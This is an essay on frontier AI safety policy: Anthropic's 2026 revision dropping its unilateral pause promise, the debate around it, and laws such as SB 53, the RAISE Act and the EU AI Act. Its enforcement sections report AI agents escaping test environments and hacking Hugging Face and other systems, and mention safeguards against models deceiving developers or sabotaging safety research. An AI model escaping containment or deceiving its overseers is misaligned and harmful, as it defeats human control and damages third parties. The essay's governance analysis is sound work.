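The policy Anthropic put into effect on 24 February 2026 separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The two differ widely at the upper thresholds. If a model could help expert teams create weapons far deadlier than Covid-19, Anthropic plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider set of uses. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that such teams would not become significantly more likely to succeed, which would probably require security at RAND's level 4, one step below the level RAND called impossible. The old policy presented some of these recommendations as Anthropic's own commitments.

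A Frontier Safety Roadmap replaces the old deadlines with public goals that Anthropic says are not hard commitments. One goal was to match or beat the combined participants in its public bug bounties at finding ways around its biological and chemical weapons filters. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), Anthropic reported reaching this goal in October 2026, almost three months early. That fits Karnofsky's view that achievable goals get results without the threat of a pause, although Anthropic both set the goal and judged whether it had met it.

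Version 3.0 still promises to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models, meaning ones that dramatically accelerate AI research. In the first, Anthropic has developed or is about to develop such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though the promise lapses if it loses its lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it will delay if necessary to match them. If just one competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but need not delay.

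These promises are unlikely to bind often. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI research, which may already satisfy the first half of the condition about a lead. The second half is almost certainly unmet, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Karnofsky described these provisions as a signal of intentions and thought their benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small.

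According to GovAI's summary of the change, Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors did not match them, and it now starts with weaker ones that it will strengthen if others do or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

### Karnofsky's case against the promise

Karnofsky had pushed for the change since February 2025 and defended it as good policy rather than a regrettable necessity. Apart from the point that the required safeguards were out of reach, his most important argument was that a promise to pause distorts the judgement of whether a model has crossed a threshold. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the upper thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, with great harm to itself and, he thought, little benefit to the public. He described enormous pressure to find that models lacked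 the capability or that the safeguards were on track. He did not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he had felt the pressure himself.

A decision that month shows how the problem could arise. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed that threshold in version 3.0 of its policy and kept only a higher one.

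The argument about distortion is strong, but it doesn't establish as much as Karnofsky needs. Any burdensome consequence, including the regulation he wants, gives a company a reason to avoid the finding that triggers it. Another remedy would be to let someone else make the finding. Later events give him some support. Under the old policy, the finding that Anthropic announced in November 2026 would probably have meant security against states or a pause. Under the new policy, the consequences for the company were much lighter, and it made the finding. But the public version of its August report had been more reassuring on the same question than the private version, so the company still had a temptation to understate the risk after the pause was removed.

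Karnofsky also argued that a pause by one company would accomplish little. Some firms not far behind the leaders would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity, so he denied that AI companies were in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would prefer that both held back and defects only for fear that the other will. He also did not expect a pause to alarm governments, because a company that stopped while the evidence was still ambiguous would seem to be raising a false alarm. He added that the company in the lead can most credibly propose that everyone stop, so falling behind could weaken the case for a pause that applied to all companies. He accepted that a unilateral pause might be right one day, but did not trust anyone to define the circumstances in advance.

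GovAI accepted much of this. It compared three courses: keeping the promise and falling behind, keeping it but using the escape clause, and dropping it openly. Using the escape clause would have given Anthropic an incentive to argue that it added little to the risk even when it added a lot. GovAI preferred dropping the promise openly, partly because it had never thought a pause likely. It still expected the change to make the release of unacceptably risky models more likely, and feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reporting. It added that if collective action was the problem, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for regulation and could have promised more on its own, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals.

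### Whether Anthropic had promised to pause

Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. His earlier writing mostly supports this. The Carnegie paper does not list a pause by one company among the benefits. In it, he expects the main effect to come from regulation, and he offers an escape clause. Even Habryka, one of the sharpest critics of the change, found what Karnofsky had told him over the years clear and consistent.

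But a promise can oblige someone to do something that is not its purpose. A builder who agrees to pay a penalty for finishing late owes the penalty, even though paying it was never the goal. The Carnegie paper makes delay part of the commitment. Anthropic's first policy was blunter: "we commit to pause", with an exception only for extreme emergencies. A reader in 2023 had good reason to take this as a promise by one company about its own conduct. Karnofsky, who did not work at Anthropic then, accepts that the company was responsible for that impression.

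People acted on Anthropic's if-then commitments. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an April 2026 blog post that collects many of the reactions, quotes Habryka as saying that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Some told him that they were ready to pause if they could not keep out state-backed hackers. When a critic complained in 2023 that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would actually pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read it. Hubinger has since said that he was describing the policy's conditions, not promising that they would never change.

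Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, accused Anthropic and its staff of using the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more open to strict regulation. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, agreed that the policy had played some part in recruitment and that he and colleagues had made it sound firmer than it was, which he called poor judgement. He disputed the charge about regulation, saying the voluntary commitments were supposed to show lawmakers what worked. He also said that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, more than a year before the public learned of it.

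Karnofsky said he had seen few specific accounts of who promised what to whom, and pointed out that revising the policy had taken a laborious year. That shows that the old policy was hard to change, but not that it was binding. Habryka said the condition that mattered in the end was whether Anthropic's leaders thought a pause was a good idea, which the policy didn't mention. He thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but held that a company that breaks a promise should still answer for it. This position is reasonable, and it leaves Karnofsky's case on the merits largely intact while making Anthropic's next commitment less credible.

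Chris Painter of METR raised the separate worry that, without a fixed threshold that can halt development, danger might build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm.

The criticism returned when Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a statement accusing the company of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers cited the dropped pause commitment. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners. Distrust of Anthropic was evidently widespread, but we can't tell from the count how many people distrusted it because it dropped the commitment.

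### Delay without a promise

In version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In the July version, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the policy did not cover.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced a delay of this kind. Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei explained that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning more reliable values and behaviour in the model. He said that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson,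 2026) reports that Anthropic had also held back general releases of new models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it improved monitoring.

The delay supports Karnofsky's claim that a company can hold back without having promised to. It also gives some reason to doubt that a short pause is costly. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened. But rumours of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had circulated that weekend, so the delay may not explain the rise. Investors who tolerate a pause of six weeks also might not tolerate the years that the old policy could have required.

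In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry needed to slow down, but still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a significantly more powerful model to build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, and in January it will decide whether its progress on security and alignment is good enough for training to begin.

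## Who enforces the commitment, from company pledges to law

A company that makes a voluntary if-then commitment writes the rule, judges whether it has complied, and can change the rule. Simeon Campos, who was then helping to draft international AI standards, published a critique of this arrangement in October 2023, a month after the first policies appeared. He compared the policies with ISO 31000, the International Organization for Standardization's general guide to managing risk.

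Under ISO 31000, an organisation first decides how much risk it will accept. It then searches systematically for threats, estimates the likelihood and severity of each, and reduces them until they fall within the limit. Anthropic's policy named capabilities that would trigger safeguards, but not how high a chance of catastrophe would be acceptable with the safeguards in place. Campos contrasted this with nuclear power, where American regulators require reactor designs to have a theoretical core damage rate of at most once in 10,000 years. Without a comparable figure, nobody could say whether ASL-3 was strict enough. Campos noted that ASL-3 left a significant chance of Russia or China stealing the weights, and he wanted experts and forecasters to estimate that chance and publish it. He also thought the name "responsible scaling" oversold the policies, and proposed "Voluntary Safety Commitments"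 instead.

Engineers understand how reactors fail far better than anyone understands how AI models fail, so a risk estimate for AI would be much less reliable. But as Campos pointed out, nuclear regulators also had little data when they began making such estimates, and they improved with practice. Supporters of RSPs also had figures in mind. Paul Christiano, who designed much of the scheme, thought it well over 90 percent likely that Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold would trigger before an irreversible catastrophe. Many people would find the remaining risk too high, but they could learn of it only from Christiano's commentary, not from the policy.

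Christiano argued that very good RSPs might cut the risk tenfold and still leave a lot of it. He did not consider them a substitute for regulation, since some companies would never adopt them, nobody would supervise them adequately, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He supported them because he expected them to make regulation easier to pass, and said he would otherwise have had significant reservations. Karnofsky largely agreed in the Carnegie Endowment paper. Campos disagreed with both about the political effect, because he feared that policies with a reassuring name would make governments think the problem was under control.

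### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the British and South Korean governments, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it. Each company was to set these thresholds with input from trusted parties such as its home government. If a company could not keep the risk below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

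The clause is a strict if-then commitment, with no exception for when rivals are careless. Anthropic's later decision to drop its pledge to pause unilaterally is hard to reconcile with it. But each company chooses its own thresholds, so it can comply by setting them high.

By the end of 2025, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, ten of them from the original sixteen. That December, Lily Stelling, Campos and two colleagues graded all twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ran from 8 to 35 percent, and a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored only 52 percent. In their frameworks, almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on tolerable risk or said which capabilities would make them pause development. The scores are low partly because the graders used the standard that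 Campos already favoured, but anyone can check those two omissions by reading the frameworks.

Some signatories also fell short in more obvious ways. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, then missed its own deadline for the final version by about three months. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published details of the model's safety testing. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The commitments don't give anyone the authority to settle such a dispute, or set a penalty for a company that breaks them.

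### Four legal texts

California's legislature tried to supply both in 2024 with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. It would also have barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and required annual independent audits. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it singled out models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, recounts that he then convened a group of experts to propose a different approach.

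The result was SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards and decides whether to deploy a model. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it makes them reasonably and in good faith. It must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models it uses internally, and it may not punish employees who tell the Attorney General about serious dangers.

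New York's RAISE Act was stricter when legislators passed it in June 2025, banning companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The amendments, signed in March 2026, replaced much of the text with California's. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act drops third-party audits and lowers fines, but still requires companies to report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator can write further rules, so New York could tighten its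 requirements without a new statute.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Most leading developers signed it, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter. Under that chapter, a company defines its own risk levels in terms of measurable capabilities, covering at least weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. It may go ahead with a model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable.

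| | SB 1047 (never took effect) | SB 53 (from January 2026) | RAISE Act as amended (from January 2027) | EU AI Act and Code (enforceable from August 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; the framework duty applies above $500 million in revenue | Much the same, for models with a link to New York | Providers of models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
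| Who sets the threshold | The law sets the harm, the company the warning signs | The company | The company | The company, under the AI Office's supervision |
| What a crossed threshold requires | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Whatever the company's framework provides | Whatever the company's framework provides | Safeguards that make the risk acceptable |
| Must the company ever stop? | Yes, if an unreasonable risk remains | Only if its framework says so | Only if its framework says so | Yes, if it judges the risk unacceptable; the Commission can also restrict a model |
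| Who checks | Yearly independent auditor, Attorney General | Attorney General | New office in the financial regulator | The Commission's AI Office, usually with outside evaluators |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

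Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares it with California's and New York's laws.

### What happens when a company weakens its framework

SB 53 and the RAISE Act turn a company's promise into a legal duty but let the company decide what to promise. A law could instead specify the dangerous capability and the required safeguards, much as nuclear regulators set a limit for core damage. None of the four texts fully does this. SB 1047 came closest, because its standard of reasonable care did not depend on what the developer had written.

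The difference matters most when a company revises its commitments. Under SB 53, a company that materially weakens its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It then has to comply only with the new text, and the law sets no standard for the justification. A company could therefore lawfully drop even a promise to pause. Anthropic had written a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and described its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary, so the promise it dropped in February 2026 was probably never enforceable under the act.

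Under SB 1047, a developer that weakened its protocol would still have owed reasonable care, and the change might have counted against it in court. A signatory of the EU Code must give its revised framework to the AI Office, and the revision doesn't change its duty under the AI Act to reduce systemic risk. That protection depends on the AI Office's willingness to tell a company that its idea of acceptable risk is wrong.

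Laws like California's may also encourage vagueness. A company takes little legal risk by promising "appropriate" measures, because that promise is harder to break than one to apply a particular safeguard at a particular test score. Defenders of the approach can answer that publication lets people compare weak frameworks with better ones. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later laws. It argues that AI changes so quickly that early rules could lock in ineffective practices, but that waiting could leave the public exposed. Karnofsky gives a similar reason for starting with voluntary commitments. This reasoning makes sense only if legislators later act on what they learn.

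In February 2026, Karnofsky wrote that much of the most promising regulation amounted to "have an RSP-ish policy", and that no law had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards or a pause. He was right about safeguards. None of the four texts prescribes a level of security against state hackers, for example, or of resistance to jailbreaks. He overstated the case on pausing. SB 1047, which both houses of California's legislature passed, would have barred some releases. The EU Code requires its signatories to hold back a model whose risk they judge unacceptable, and European law lets the Commission restrict a model's access to the market. But the American laws that were enacted do not require any company to stop unless it has promised to.

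### Enforcement so far

The first public test of SB 53 came within weeks of its taking effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating required special safeguards against the model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

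OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also admitted that it had no definitive test of such autonomy and relied on approximate ones. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best results on tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the wording ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

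The two sides disagreed about the "if" of a commitment OpenAI had written itself. Before 2026, OpenAI's reading would have been final, but under SB 53 a court could reject it. OpenAI could also have avoided the dispute by amending the framework before the release, which is why Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law sets a low floor.

In a much more serious event in July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The act counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but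 that means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A further clause covers models that deceive their developers to get round controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawmakers had set the threshold so high that it excluded what looks like a warning sign of the danger they had in mind. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it the month after the attack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

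Other states also reacted, and a coalition of 15 demanded an explanation, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. In its August letter, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) faulted OpenAI for failing to confirm that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Bonta alleged that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control, but broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had escaped. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged more than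 80 losses of control to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. OpenAI says it is building more isolated test environments and adding monitoring. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The suit shows another way to enforce a voluntary commitment. If a company falsely tells the public that it follows certain safeguards, a prosecutor can treat the statement as deception, even if no AI law covers the case. The penalties may be modest. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, so 80 incidents, at one violation each, would total $400,000. A court could count far more violations, for instance one for each person OpenAI misled. Bonta also wants orders that would make OpenAI change how it tests models, and these probably matter more than the money.

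The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and impose the fines in the table, as The Next Web reported that month. For the smallest company that SB 53's framework duty covers, with $500 million in revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and the European maximum is at least fifteen times as large.

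On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research prevents the Commission from regulating such testing. If they are right, the law is weakest during development, when Karnofsky's example would already require a company to keep a dangerous model secure.

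Federal action has not displaced the state laws. In July 2025, Congress rejected a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI rules, as the California Attorney General's Office noted. President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation that December, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act days later, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law. The federal government can challenge state laws in court, and Congress could still override them, but in November 2026 California was still working out how to implement SB 53.

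### Independent audit

All of these laws depend on someone being able to find out what a company has done. A tester who can only send questions to a model can check whether its safeguards hold. Britain's AI Safety Institute did this in 2024 and found leading models easy to jailbreak. But checking whether a company followed its own framework requires internal documents, unpublished test results and conversations with staff. METR had such access at Anthropic in 2026, by agreement with the company. Bonta had a subpoena, but Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that he complained of receiving little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

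The law does little to secure this access. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors and to report how much they were involved with each new model, but the developer can lawfully report that they were not involved. It can also redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes if it explains the redactions and keeps the unredacted text for five years. The EU Code generally requires independent outside evaluators, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find a qualified evaluator.

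Karnofsky gave two reasons why Anthropic's 2026 policy requires outside review only at a very high level of capability. A reviewer would see highly sensitive information and could then criticise the company publicly, while the company could hardly rebut the criticism without revealing secrets. There was also almost no experience with such reviews, as Anthropic's pilot had covered only one of its four categories of threat. Karnofsky thought the requirement should ideally apply from a somewhat lower level. He hoped committing to later reviews would push the company to practise now and encourage reviewers to prepare.

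Finding independent reviewers may be harder than giving them access. Many of Anthropic's employees share social circles with people at AI safety nonprofits, and the employees' donations could become a major source of the nonprofits' income. Karnofsky wanted reviewers without such ties, and doubted that government agencies would want to judge individual companies in public. There are so few experts that they often move between AI companies and the organizations that scrutinize them. Of the people who wrote or advised on *Trust but Verify*, one has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives the companies' incident reports.
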